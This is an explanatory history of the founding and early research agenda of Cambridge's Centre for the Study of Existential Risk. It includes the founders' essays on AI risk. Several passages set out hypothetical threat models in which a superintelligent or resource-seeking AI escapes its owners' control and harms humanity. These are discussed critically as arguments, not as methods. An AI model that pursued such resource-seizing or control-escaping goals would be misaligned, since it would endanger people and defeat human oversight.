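# The founding agenda of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

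## Who founded the centre and what they proposed in 2012

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) is a Cambridge University research centre whose staff study dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently set civilisation back, and look for ways to make them less likely. Its founders are Huw Price, a philosopher, Martin Rees, an astronomer, and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped create the internet telephone service Skype. In 2012 they proposed a centre at Cambridge to examine whether new technologies, including artificial intelligence (AI), might cause human extinction. Few researchers worked on the subject, which was somewhat associated with science fiction, and the founders made its poor reputation part of their case for the centre.

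### From Copenhagen to Cambridge

Price and Tallinn met at a conference on the nature of time, held by FQxI, an organisation for research on foundational questions in physics. It ran from 27 August to 1 September 2011, first aboard a ship from Bergen and then in Copenhagen. Price was on the organising committee, and Tallinn gave a talk about AI on 30 August. An audience member summarised the talk the next day in a blog post, *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011). According to the post, Tallinn had no doubt that people would soon build an AI superior to themselves, feared that it would wipe them out, and wished that more people would think about the risk. The blogger expected such machines to take much longer to build and doubted that an intelligent species would destroy life without a reason, but conceded in the comments that Tallinn had raised a good point.

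During the conference the two men happened to share a taxi to a dinner, as Hebden reported in *Playing with Technological Dominoes* (2015). Price asked Tallinn what he was doing these days, and Tallinn said he spent much of his time persuading others to take the risk from AI more seriously. In his New York Times essay *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* (2013), Price recalled that Tallinn thought an accident involving AI was as likely to kill him as heart disease or cancer. In an earlier account, Price said Tallinn thought it more likely, but only in his pessimistic moments. Price did not share the estimate. He had heard it suggested that AI might be dangerous, but he had never met anyone from the software business who treated it as a pressing concern.

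Tallinn had come to the subject in 2007, when he found an online essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who predicted that machines cleverer than people would end human civilisation. Tallinn had sold his Skype shares after eBay bought the company and was looking for something to do. According to Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, he wrote a program to collect Yudkowsky's articles and posts, more than 1,000 of them, and spent most of a year reading them. The two then talked for four hours in a California café, and Tallinn gave $5,000 to the institute where Yudkowsky worked.

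Price was on his way to Cambridge to become Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy. Russell spent his last years campaigning against nuclear weapons, the part of his work that Price most admires, according to the University of Cambridge's *A Fair Go*. Price also knew Rees, whose lectures he had enjoyed as a doctoral student. Rees was now master of Trinity College and a former president of the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences. He had written about catastrophic risk since *Our Final Century* (2003), which warned that humanity could destroy itself.

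Rees worried most about biotechnology. He explained why in one of several interviews with CSER's leaders that the Templeton World Charity Foundation published around 2017. Nuclear bombs and power stations need large, purpose-built facilities, so inspectors have some hope of knowing who is building them. The equipment for altering a virus is small, and many university and industrial laboratories have it for legitimate reasons. Rees could not imagine an inspection regime that would rule out misuse, and he thought a few people could start a global pandemic "by error or by terror".

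Price saw a role for himself as "a kind of catalyst between these two activists", Tallinn and Rees. He and Rees planned for Tallinn to give a public lecture in Cambridge so that all three could meet, and Hebden reported that they agreed at that meeting to establish the centre. The lecture was evidently the one Tallinn gave at Corpus Christi College on 1 February 2012 as the guest of the university's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP). His theme was an "intelligence stairway", in which evolution produced humans, whose power to shape the future exceeds evolution's own, and human technology might now produce machines more powerful than humans.

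The lecture relied on two ideas. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the broad range of intellectual tasks that humans can. Narrow AI handles one kind of problem. In the Templeton World Charity Foundation interviews, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, CSER's executive director, gave the example of Deep Blue, a program that could beat a chess grandmaster but could not play checkers or make a cup of tea.

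The other idea, the intelligence explosion, comes from I. J. Good, a Cambridge-trained mathematician who worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In a 1965 paper, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man" (quoted in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*). Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make. He expected great benefits from it, though he noted that its value could turn out to be negative.

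Tallinn told his Cambridge audience that nobody knew how probable AGI was, but that the subject deserved attention because the probability was above zero (Loveless, 2012, *The Intelligence Stairway*). He thought AGI would most likely emerge by accident, from a bug in an AI program, and he wanted policies to guard against that. John Naughton, who described the evening in *Are we really "evolution's biggest mistake"?*, found the packed house "intrigued but unconvinced". One listener thought chess programs and Apple's assistant Siri were poor evidence of how far computers had come. Naughton was unconvinced too, but he could easily picture nanotechnology or a genetically modified organism running out of control. He wondered whether people dismissed the same worry about computers only because they could not conceive of a machine smarter than themselves.

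### The proposal and the case for it

The founders made the project public in June 2012 by launching a website for what they then called the Cambridge Project for Existential Risk. The Kurzweil Library's *The Cambridge Project for Existential Risk* (2012) quoted the website's text on 29 June. The founders listed dangers from AI, biotechnology and artificial life, nanotechnology, and possible extreme effects of human-caused climate change. They admitted that the seriousness of these risks was hard to assess, but said "that in itself seems a cause for concern". They wanted a multidisciplinary centre within the university to both study and reduce the risks, and they hoped to "steer a small fraction of Cambridge's great intellectual resources", and of its scientific reputation, towards securing the long-term future of the species. The University of Cambridge's *Ensuring the human race has a long-term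 future* repeats that sentence, adding only the aim of "safely harnessing" technological power. Rees told Hebden that the founders wanted "more and better-directed technology"; they did not want to halt it.

AI was only one of the risks on the list, and Hebden credited Rees with the list's breadth. The founders later differed on which risks mattered most. Tallinn told Popular Science that the other risks were "really just gateway drugs". He thought worry about climate change might draw people in, and hoped the danger from AI would then persuade them to stay. In the Templeton interviews, Rees placed cyber attacks and the misuse of biotechnology among the near-term threats and thought a runaway AI rather remote. Price said that if any risk would keep him up at night, it was AI. He reasoned that synthetic biology promised many benefits with a tail of dangers, while AI seemed likely to turn out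 either very well or very badly.

The website initially listed eight advisers. Those from Cambridge were the philosopher Tim Crane, the risk expert David Spiegelhalter and David Cleevely, the founding director of the centre that had hosted Tallinn's lecture. The outsiders included the geneticist George Church, the physicist Max Tegmark, who had helped Price organise the Copenhagen conference, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford research centre that already worked on existential risk. As the advisory board grew, Price told Hebden that the founders had chosen extremely well-respected people "to counter any perception of flakiness".

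By August, when Price and Tallinn published an essay on the dangers of AI, the project had thus been public for some weeks. The University of Cambridge followed with its own announcement on 25 November 2012, under the title *Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future*. It covered developments in biotechnology and nanotechnology, extreme climate change "and even artificial intelligence", though AI took up most of the article. (The article places Good's 1965 paper in the magazine New Scientist. The paper in fact appeared in *Advances in Computers*, as the library record for *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) confirms.)

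Price argued for a centre in that announcement. He told the University of Cambridge that nobody could predict with certainty what AGI would do, and that with so much at stake, this ignorance was itself a reason for research. Taken alone, the argument is too broad, since it would justify research into any catastrophe someone could imagine. But Price asked only for "a little of our intellectual resources", to shift some probability from bad outcomes to good ones.

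Price also explained why the research did not already exist. The ideas sounded like science fiction, so scholars who cared about their standing avoided them. He argued that, to the extent the risks were real, it was "an additional danger" if they remained outside serious investigation for such sociological reasons. His argument weakens the inference that a danger must be small if respectable scientists ignore it, though it does not show that any of the risks is real, and Price did not claim that it did. It also explains why the founders wanted Cambridge, which was old and eminent enough to lend the subject what Price called "academic respectability". He told the news agency AFP that the aim was to push the subject forward "in the respectable scientific community", a remark BBC News quoted in *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied*.

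The BBC illustrated that report with a picture of the Terminator. Other outlets ran headlines about a "Terminator centre" and killer robots, which the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Terminator studies and the silliness heuristic* collected. The coverage supported Price's point about the subject's image. Some reporters also added nuclear war to the agenda. Millennium Post's *Cambridge University set to open centre for 'terminator studies'* (2012) listed it as one of four threats the centre would study, and Coghlan's *Mega-risks that could drive us to extinction* (2012) also included it. The founders had not put it on their list, and Price said in the Templeton interviews that nuclear war had never been a central concern of CSER.

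The centre was still only a plan when the university announced it in November 2012. It had no premises or long-term funding, as its acting manager acknowledged about nine months later in *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study*, a post that also reported a first seed donation from Tallinn.

### What the founders meant by existential risk

Price gave the founders' working definition in January 2013. By existential risks they meant, roughly, catastrophic risks to the human species that are "our fault", because they arise from human technologies. An asteroid or an extreme volcanic eruption could also wipe people out, but the founders left such risks aside because scientists had studied them comparatively well and because they were, arguably, comparatively minor. Most of the uncertainty lay with technology, so it most needed attention. Rees likewise told Coghlan that the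 project concerned threats "stemming from human activity".

Ó hÉigeartaigh defined existential risk more widely in the Templeton World Charity Foundation interviews, as a risk that might wipe out humanity or "permanently and drastically reduce our potential for future flourishing". This definition includes natural disasters, and his first example was an asteroid impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs. It also includes disasters that people survive, such as a nuclear war after which the survivors could not rebuild civilisation.

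CSER's priorities did not change, because the founders' reason for them does not depend on the definition. Ó hÉigeartaigh pointed out that the last very large impact happened 65 million years ago and that some 70,000 years have passed since a volcanic eruption came close to ending the species. One such impact in 65 million years is, very crudely, a one in 650,000 chance per century. New technologies have no comparable record from which to calculate the risk. Price's rough guess for both AI and synthetic biology was between zero and 10 per cent over the current century, and he stressed that this was a philosopher's guess, drawn mostly from conversations with people who knew more.

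The wider definition also suits the way researchers work. Catherine Rhodes, CSER's academic project manager, told the same interviewer that biological threats include natural influenza pandemics, antibiotic resistance (which human behaviour makes worse), and the accidental or deliberate release of an engineered organism. A centre that studied only risks that are "our fault" would have to split that work in two, even though a government preparing for a pandemic needs much the same vaccines and hospitals whatever the source of the virus.

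Price likewise did not want researchers to draw a sharp line between existential risks and merely catastrophic ones, since they raise such similar questions. But he still saw a reason to keep the extreme case in mind, which he took from the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit. Unlike most people, Parfit saw an enormous difference between a disease that kills 98 per cent of humanity and one that kills everyone, because the deaths of the last two per cent would also prevent every later generation, possibly many billions of people, from existing.

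## The founders' two essays on the danger from AI

In the November 2012 announcement, Price said that ignorance about AGI was a reason to study it. He and Tallinn had already written an essay, *Artificial intelligence – can we keep it in the box?*, explaining why they expected danger from AI. It was written for The Conversation, a website where academics address the general public. CSER's copy, *AI — Can we keep it in the box?* (2012), is dated 5 August. Price made the case again on his own, with different arguments, in a New York Times essay in January 2013.

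### A fixed bar and a rising curve

Price and Tallinn first addressed sceptics who thought machines would never match human intelligence. The sceptics could point to AI's history of hype alternating with "AI winters", when promised abilities failed to appear and funding fell. The founders replied that flying machines once had an equally poor record. They argued that birds showed heavier-than-air flight was possible, just as brains show that human-level intelligence is possible in a box the size of a skull. In their view, anyone who thinks technology can never get that far needs to explain what would stop it.

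The founders pictured human intelligence as a fixed bar and AI as a curve rising towards it, and wrote that "a steeply rising curve and a horizontal line seem destined to intersect!" Part of the rise came from hardware. Moore's law, the prediction that the computing power on a chip doubles every two years, showed little sign of slowing, and at that rate power grows about a thousandfold in 20 years. The rest came from narrow AI. By their count, machines had already beaten people at chess, trivia games, flying, driving, financial trading and the recognition of faces, speech and handwriting, though including driving was generous because driverless cars were still experimental.

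Most of the abilities on that list are useful, and the founders did not expect chess programs to cause a catastrophe. They worried about the domains that control the speed and direction of technological progress, above all programming. Once computers write better programs than people do, Good's intelligence explosion could begin, and progress would move at the speed of computer hardware instead of the speed of human thought and conversation. The mathematician and science fiction author Vernor Vinge called this point the "technological singularity". He expected computers to be only briefly as smart as people before surpassing them.

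Love, happiness and even survival matter to people because of an evolutionary history they share with other animals but not with computer programs, so there is no reason to expect machines to have human values by default. There is probably no reason to expect hostility either, since that too is an animal emotion. The founders thought the machines might be indifferent, and care about people as much as people care about "the bugs on the windscreen". They offered gorillas as a precedent. Few humans bear gorillas any ill will, but gorillas are dying out, mainly because humans control the environment in ways that harm them.

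Price and Tallinn attributed much of this reasoning to unnamed "pessimists", but they spoke more directly for themselves about what people should do. They compared AI to a suspicious package, which a bomb squad sends an expensive robot to inspect even though very few such packages turn out to be bombs. They thought AI deserved the same caution even if there were good reason to think the risk very small, and that nobody knew enough to say it was. They were more hopeful about AI in one respect, because a suspicious package has already been packed, while hundreds of developers were still building AI and could make it safer. The founders wanted people to stop treating intelligent machines as science fiction and to begin research on how to make them safe.

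### What intelligence does

Price rested his New York Times essay on three propositions:

- Human intelligence is an accident of biology. Evolution had to produce a brain that fits through a birth canal and uses something like 1,000 calories a day, and it had to start from whatever animals already existed.
- This intelligence is nevertheless essential to people. It accounts for their success as a species and more or less makes them who they are.
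- Technology will probably allow people to escape the biological limits, by altering their own minds or by building machines with comparable abilities.

Price compared human intelligence to Mount Fuji. In this comparison, people have lived on the same peak for hundreds of generations and dominate the land around it, but technology may soon reshape the mountain or raise higher ones nearby. Price said he saw "no compelling grounds for confidence" that humans would come through this in reasonable shape. He thought the lack of such grounds was enough to justify concern, though he did not predict disaster.

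The third proposition is the most contested, and Price spent much of the essay defending it. When people complained that nobody can say what intelligence is, he replied that they should think about what it does. Humans are much better than other species at controlling their environment, so one can ask whether machines might control it better still, without using the word "intelligence". To people who believe that computers will never write philosophy or appreciate the sublime, he replied that a machine may not need these abilities to take control. Price also mentioned the worry about "dumb optimizers", machines with simple goals such as making furniture, which work out that they could make vastly more of it by seizing resources that people need to survive.

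Price had two further replies to those who doubt that machines can match the brain. The first, which he called "the blow to the head", was that most of what makes humans clever happens inside the skull, where scientists can examine it, and that once they understand it they will know, at least in principle, how to do it artificially. He conceded that biology might have reached some fundamental maximum, or that the brain might baffle scientists for a very long time, but he asked whether anyone would bet their grandchildren on it. In the second, "the blow from below", he asked the doubters how far AI could progress, and whether a machine could do what a fish or an early mammal does. Wherever they drew the line, he argued, they would have to name the next thing that biology achieved and no machine could. He had no idea what a plausible answer would be.

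He was still less pessimistic than Tallinn and had not seen a strong case for the gloom Tallinn had expressed in the taxi. He also reported meeting a Cambridge zoologist who feared designer bacteria and found the danger from AI comparatively far-fetched.

Price ended with a comparison he credited to Tallinn. Most people agree that wearing a seat belt makes sense, even though accidents are rare and a belt occasionally makes an injury worse. Yet many don't wear one in taxis, out of optimism or fear of offending the driver. Price suspected that people neglect catastrophic risks for similar reasons.

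### Whether the research is worth its cost

The suspicious package and the seat belt both illustrate an argument about expected value, which weighs a loss by the chance that it will happen. Let *p* be the chance of a disaster, *L* the loss it would cause, *r* the share of the risk that research would remove and *c* the cost of the research. The research is worthwhile if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*.

The figures below are invented. They suppose a research programme that costs £10 million and value each life at £1 million.

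| Case | *p* | *r* | *L* | *p* × *r* × *L* | Worth £10 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research helps slightly | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 7 billion lives | £700 million | Yes |
| Research has no effect | 1 in 1,000 | 0 | 7 billion lives | £0 | No |
| Research backfires slightly | 1 in 1,000 | −1 in 10,000 | 7 billion lives | −£700 million | No |
| Tiny chance, vast loss | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 10 million billion lives | £1 billion | Yes |

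In the top row, the programme pays for itself 70 times over while removing only a ten-thousandth of a small risk, so the founders could ask for so little and still have a strong case. But the result depends on *r*, which the founders assumed in both essays. They argued for *p* and *L*, giving reasons to think that dangerous AI was possible and that the loss would be enormous, but they described no research project that would reduce the danger. In The Conversation they wrote only that "there may well be things we can do now".

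The seat belt comparison comes closest to addressing the problem, because it allows for protection that backfires. But crash records show that belts help on average, and in 2012 nobody had comparable records for AI safety research. Such research could even do harm if it taught someone how to build a dangerous machine sooner. The founders' best defence is that nobody can estimate *r* without trying some of the research. A small first programme could be worth funding for what researchers learn from it, even if it removes no risk. That defence does not justify a large programme whose researchers never find anything that works.

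Another problem is that, with a large enough *L*, the same calculation would justify research into almost any catastrophe, however fanciful. In the bottom row, the chance of disaster is a million times smaller than in the top row, yet the research looks even more worthwhile because the loss includes a huge number of people who might live in the future.

Dylan Evans, a writer and company founder, made this objection in *The Great AI Swindle* (2015). He compared the case for worrying about AI to "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which a mugger asks the philosopher Pascal for his wallet and promises to pay back more than it holds. Pascal refuses, so the mugger keeps raising the offer until handing over the wallet seems rational even if the chance of payment is tiny. Evans thought that people who feared AI used "billions of imaginary future people" in much the same way. He also accused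 them of vanity and of drawing donations away from better causes, though their motives don't affect the size of the risk.

Evans's objection weakens the founders' claim that caution would make sense even if the risk were very small. It does less to weaken their main case, because they did not think the risk was tiny. Price's guess for this century went as high as 10 per cent. At a risk of one in 1,000, the lives of people already born are enough to justify the hypothetical programme, without counting future generations.

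Price returned to the question a decade later with Matthew Connelly, then CSER's director. In *Nature and the Machines* (2023), they proposed that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. This rearranges the same inequality, so that one may ignore a risk when *p* is below *c* ÷ (*r* × *L*). That threshold approaches zero as *L* grows, so the rule does not solve the problem of Pascal's mugger.

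Price and Connelly also looked for an acceptable level of risk. They estimated that commercial aviation has about three serious accidents a year, with some 100,000 flights a day, or roughly one accident per 10 million flights. They called this rate a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the human species. The bound is hard to apply because nobody has said what the equivalent of one flight would be for AI.

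### Weak steps and early objections

A curve can rise forever without reaching a bar set above it. If a technology gains 40 points in its first decade, 20 in its second and 10 in its third, and its gains keep halving, it will never reach 80, so it will never meet a bar set at 100. Moore's law was also a prediction about chips, and the founders had no measure that put chips and human ability on the same scale. They admitted this when they wrote that nobody knew how large the gap was between the curve and the bar.

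The brain shows that a physical system can reach human-level intelligence, but not when engineers will build a machine that does. Birds likewise showed that flight was possible, but a medieval inventor who concluded from them that aeroplanes could be built would have been right centuries early. Vinge did give dates. In 1993 he expected superhuman machines between 2005 and 2030, as Markoff (2016) recalled in the New York Times.

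Eyal Dechter, who was then working on an AI algorithm with "something evolutionary about it", read Price's essay and wrote in *Is AI scary?* (2013) that he was "not remotely worried". He thought his many months of work had made him an informed pessimist about the technology, and he responded in particular to the blow to the head. Price came close to answering him in the passage Dechter quoted, where he accepted that the brain might defeat researchers for the foreseeable future and objected only to staking everything on it. Dechter's experience was decent evidence that human-level AI was not close in 2013, but weaker evidence about the rest of the century.

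Indifference alone would also not be enough to cause disaster. Humans are indifferent to most species, and some do well as a result, including the cockroaches and rats that Price himself mentioned. To ruin humanity, an indifferent machine would also need a goal that conflicts with human survival, the ability to achieve it, and a way to escape the people trying to stop it. The furniture factory example supplies a motive, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, but it does not explain how the factory would escape its owners' control. Unlike gorillas, which did not design humans, people design AI and may be able to give it goals that include human welfare. The founders would have agreed, since they wanted research for that purpose.

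In *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, the AI researcher Mark Bishop responded to a warning about AI from the physicist Stephen Hawking. Bishop thought Hawking was wrong to fear that machines would make humans redundant, but essentially right that the widespread use of autonomous machines posed an existential danger. This position is compatible with Price's earlier advice to ask what machines do, because a machine that lacks some human faculty can still control things that people depend on.

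The roboticist Alan Winfield objected to the attention the subject was getting. He had already said in *Artificial intelligence will not turn into a Frankenstein's monster* (2014) that the "doomsayers" were wrong. Some weeks later, in *We should not be privileging the singularity hypothesis* (2014), he accused them of singling out one speculative possibility and neglecting climate change and bioterrorism. He asked readers to imagine someone listing the nightmares that might follow from faster-than-light travel, until they forgot about the climate and wanted to halt all research on such travel.

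The founders' argument from nature partly answers this objection, because brains exist and nobody has seen anything travel faster than light. The founders had also included climate change and biotechnology in their list of risks. When the journal Nature published a similar complaint in 2023, Price and Connelly called it absurd to assume that people cannot worry about two things at once. That is fair with regard to attention, but donors who fund research on AI give up whatever the same money would have achieved against a pandemic.

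Readers who already feared AI had a different reaction. A member of LessWrong, an online forum that Yudkowsky founded, posted a link to the New York Times essay under the title *NYT Article about Existential Risk from AI*. The member found nothing in it that was new to the forum's readers, but was interested to see the subject getting "more mainstream attention". A commenter praised Price for understanding that AI can be dangerous without being malicious, and for not mentioning the Terminator.

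Another reader pointed out that the philosopher David Chalmers, whose analysis Price and Tallinn had recommended in 2012, had already restated the argument without using the concept of intelligence. In his version, people can create systems with more of some self-amplifying capacity than they have themselves, and increases in that capacity go along with changes in things people care about. The founders thus mainly brought an existing argument, backed by their reputations, to people who had not met it.

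### The later restatement and the forecasts in 2026

Price restated the case in *We need the best of human intelligence* (2016), an essay first published by the magazine Aeon. He kept the point about the birth canal, but instead of relying on Moore's law, he cited real progress in understanding how intelligence works and AI's commercial value, which was attracting huge investment. He also reported that most AI specialists thought human-level AI more likely than not within the century. This did not mean they expected an intelligence explosion to follow, and Markoff wrote in the same year that most AI researchers still discounted one.

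Price now asked for more than safety. He borrowed another image from Tallinn, in which humanity sets out into space in a fleet of giant ships. The passengers would need to be able to control the ships, but also to know where they were going. Price thought people still knew little about which futures with AI would be good.

The only rough date in the 2012 essay came from the philosophers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who suggested that by the middle of this century people might be able to scan a human brain and reproduce its performance in a computer. Hui's *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans* (2012) reported a looser forecast from Price, "some time in this or the next century". Progress came through machine learning, in which programs learn from data, and did not require copying a brain. But the founders were right to watch for software that writes software. In *Research acceleration*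 (2026), OpenAI measured how much coding agents speed up AI research and where their performance remains uneven. The agents complete 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. They succeed at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but fail at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for running models, and OpenAI still describes humans as central to the work.

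Researchers disagree about whether this will lead to an explosion. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind put the chance of AI that outperforms every human expert before 2029 at around 20 per cent, while the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50. Erdil doubts that AI systems with a fixed supply of computing power can keep speeding up their own improvement for long before progress stalls, as on the levelling curve. Yet his median date for full automation is 2040, about a decade before the date in the 2012 essay. The two also discussed whether AI will care about humans by default, and how much it matters that today's systems mostly seem nice. Price and Tallinn had assumed that machines without an animal past would have no such concern, but today's systems learn from what people have written.

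## How the proposal became a research programme, 2013 to 2018

In their essays, the founders called for research but did not say what the researchers would do. The founders had to work that out before anyone would pay for the research, and they spent nearly three years finding a funder for a full programme.

### Looking for money

Soon after the university's announcement in November 2012, Price asked FHI whether the two groups could apply for grants together. In January 2013 they first applied to the European Research Council, which funds research for the European Union. They proposed "A New Science of Existential Risk", a five-year programme led by Price, Rees, Nick Bostrom and Partha Dasgupta, a Cambridge economist who worked on sustainability and on what people owe to future generations.

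In August 2013 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had a doctorate in genomics and managed research programmes at FHI, became CSER's acting manager, expecting to stay six to twelve months. Tallinn's seed donation bought out part of his time. Cambridge's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH) agreed to host CSER and handle its logistics.

The European application passed the first two rounds and failed in the last. Ó hÉigeartaigh said the reviewers had ranked it very highly, but that it was always a long shot because the applicants wanted a lot of money for something that was not a "traditional" discipline. This is the applicants' account, not the funder's, but it is consistent with a second failed application, which CSER made to Britain's Arts and Humanities Research Council in the autumn of 2013.

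Beckstead (2014), in *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014*, recorded how little CSER had to live on. (Beckstead worked at FHI and warned readers that he might be inclined to ask easy questions.) Tallinn had given £60,000, some of which CSER had already spent. A further £24,000 allowed Ó hÉigeartaigh to move to Cambridge and work there four days a week. CSER also had a promise of £50,000 a year, probably for three years, but it needed another £20,000 a year to employ a single postdoc, a researcher who has recently finished a doctorate. Ó hÉigeartaigh explained what larger sums would buy:

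| Sum | What CSER would do with it |
|---|---|
| £60,000 to £100,000 | Top up the money for one postdoc, hire an assistant project manager for a year, hold more workshops |
| £1.5 million to £2 million | Employ a director, four postdocs and a half-time administrator for three years |
| About £5 million | Carry out the plan in the large rejected application, with a director, eight or nine postdocs, a project manager and an administrator |

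He thought CSER needed something close to the middle sum to get started, and that one postdoc working for a few years would be a poor test of the idea. CSER was preparing to apply for £1.5 million from a foundation that Beckstead did not name.

Accounts of Ó hÉigeartaigh's start at CSER differ. Hebden dated it to November 2012, when Price first approached FHI. In April 2014, Beckstead gave Ó hÉigeartaigh's title as academic project manager and reported that he was moving from 30 to 80 per cent of his time at CSER. According to the University of Cambridge's *Existential Risk*, a case study the university submitted to a national research assessment, his Cambridge employment began in April 2015. By then CSER was calling him executive director, and later that year he left FHI to do the job full time. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh* describes him as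 CSER's founding executive director, which is right, although he did not hold the title from the start.

### The first recruits

In March 2015 CSER (2015) advertised up to four postdoctoral posts on a project called "Towards a Science of Extreme Technological Risk". Three pieces of work were ready to begin. Dasgupta would guide research on the ethics and evaluation of such risks. William Sutherland, a conservation biologist, would guide work on horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of new risks and opportunities. Robert Doubleday of CSaP would guide work on responsible innovation. Applicants could also propose other projects that served CSER's aims, in no more than 1,500 words.

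Ó hÉigeartaigh posted the advertisement on LessWrong, where a possible applicant asked what counted as a "relevant field". The three senior academics were an economist, a conservation biologist and someone with a doctorate in geography, and the applicant could not see what they had in common. Price had no account on the forum, so he replied through Ó hÉigeartaigh. He wrote that the academics all wanted to apply their expertise to extreme risks from new technologies, and that CSER would not list the eligible fields because some applicants would have ideas that nobody there had thought of. He said the field was "still taking shape" and he wanted recruits to help design it. He expected them to publish mainly in their home disciplines' journals, which would spread awareness of the risks, and expected most of them to go on to careers in those disciplines.

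The reader also asked who would supervise a postdoc whose subject nobody at the centre knew. Ó hÉigeartaigh replied by describing a case from the previous year. A candidate had wanted to model the extreme risks of cooling the planet with sulphate particles and to study the policy questions. CSER could advise on policy but not on the modelling, so it arranged for a climate specialist to help and for the candidate to spend time with that specialist's group in Germany. The funder turned the proposal down. The reader found Ó hÉigeartaigh's answer much clearer than the advertisement.

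Price's plan helped young researchers, who need publications that future employers will recognise. But if a philosopher publishes in philosophy journals and an ecologist in ecology journals, few readers see both, and it is hard for anyone to judge whether their work together forms a science of extreme risk.

CSER hired three people:

- Shahar Avin came from Google in September 2015, with a background in the philosophy of science. He was to develop several possible projects and choose among them after a visit to FHI.
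- Yang Liu came from Columbia University in October to work on problems in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, that bear on long-term AI.
- Bonnie Wintle was to arrive in February 2016 from an Australian centre for biosecurity risk and lead the horizon scanning with Sutherland's group. She had already worked on software that automates such searches.

Only Wintle fitted one of the three prepared projects, so Price had evidently meant what he said about letting recruits shape the field. The other two projects, on evaluation and responsible innovation, were left without a postdoc, and CSER advertised both again that autumn.

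### Managing Extreme Technological Risk

By then CSER had a grant for a three-year project, which Price led from October 2015 to September 2018, according to the Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*. In the foundation's interviews, Ó hÉigeartaigh said that the grant paid for five postdocs, one more than he had hoped in 2014 to employ with the middle sum. He also said that CSER, with other funders, built a larger set of projects around their work, including research on synthetic biology and environmental tipping points.

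Price told Hebden that CSER's overall goal was to "write a manual, metaphorically speaking" for managing such risks. The researchers planned to start with a rough model of what the manual should contain, put some of it into practice, and revise it based on what worked. CSER called this its flagship project and added the hypothesis that people from different disciplines would find things they would otherwise miss if they studied these risks together in one centre with close links to technologists and policymakers. This is difficult to test because there is no way to know what the same researchers would have found in separate departments over the same three years.

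The first strand of work was on evaluation. Economists using cost-benefit analysis put a money value on a policy's good and bad effects and recommend the policy if the good ones are worth more. In an April 2015 job notice, *Postdoctoral researcher*, CSER aimed to find the limits of this method for extreme technological risk, develop a better version, and work out how much reducing such risks matters compared with other global priorities.

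One of the limits concerns time. Economists usually discount future effects, so that at a rate *d* a loss *L* that occurs in *t* years counts today as

*L* ÷ (1 + *d*)^*t*.

At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, the deaths of a billion people 500 years from now count for about as much as 380 deaths today. Someone who finds that absurd can lower the rate for lives, or refuse to discount them at all, but then the distant future may outweigh everything that matters to people now. The formula also doesn't settle whether it is a loss if future people never exist, which is a question in population ethics. CSER's *Four new positions at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* (2015) included that question in the strand, along with the difficulty of judging small probabilities of large payoffs. That difficulty is behind Pascal's mugging, one of the main objections to the founders' argument,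 and CSER was paying a philosopher or economist to work on it.

A debate at CSER in March 2015 had already shown how hard it is to weigh the risks of research against its benefits. Researchers had altered the bird flu virus H5N1 so that it passed through the air between ferrets. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, calculated that each year of such work in one laboratory was equivalent to causing at least 2,000 deaths, because an escape was unlikely but could kill more than a billion people. He told Hebden that the research was too dangerous even if his estimate was 1,000 times too high and the true figure was two deaths. Derek Smith, a Cambridge biologist who had co-written one of the original studies, replied that the work was essential for knowing whether to spend millions on preparing for a natural pandemic. In Hebden's account, Smith put no number on that benefit, so it could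 not be compared numerically with Lipsitch's estimate.

CSER next turned to horizon scanning. Sutherland's group already searched for emerging threats to wildlife, and CSER wanted to know how far the same techniques would work for extreme technological risks and where the two cases differ. Price conceded in the Templeton interviews that experts are notoriously bad at prediction, but thought there was a case for trying. Scans for extreme risks are obviously harder to check. Ecologists can go back to an old scan after ten years and count how many of its warnings came true. People scanning for the end of civilisation will never have a list of past cases, so they can at most check whether they spotted the technologies and the smaller accidents.

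The third strand grew out of Price's complaint in 2012 that scientists avoided existential risk because it sounded disreputable. CSER now hypothesised that the culture of science is in some ways badly suited to managing extreme risks over the long term, and asked whether "tweaking" scientific practice would help. One topic was inductive risk, the danger of doing harm by accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. Scientists normally demand strong evidence before they announce a discovery, because a false one wastes their colleagues' time. But if the discovery is that an experiment might cause a catastrophe, waiting for strong evidence could do more harm than raising a false alarm.

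CSER also held a workshop with a research project on expert disagreement, as a first step towards a "maverick room", a safe space for fringe ideas. One drawback is that most fringe ideas are wrong, and such a room would protect them from ridicule along with the few good ones. Adrian Currie, a philosopher who joined CSER in June 2016, examined what kind of creativity research on existential risk needs.

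In its work on responsible innovation, CSER asked how to make the developers of powerful technologies more alert to risk without discouraging innovation, and what it could learn from how societies had governed earlier technologies. Price's answer was social pressure. He said in the interviews that technologists want the approval of their peers, so a company or laboratory that behaves carelessly should feel some stigma. He thought even Google needed nudging, and he approved of the "very big nudge" that London's authorities had just given the taxi company Uber. But that nudge came from a regulator rather than from peers, and stigma would do little to stop the few malicious people whom Rees feared most.

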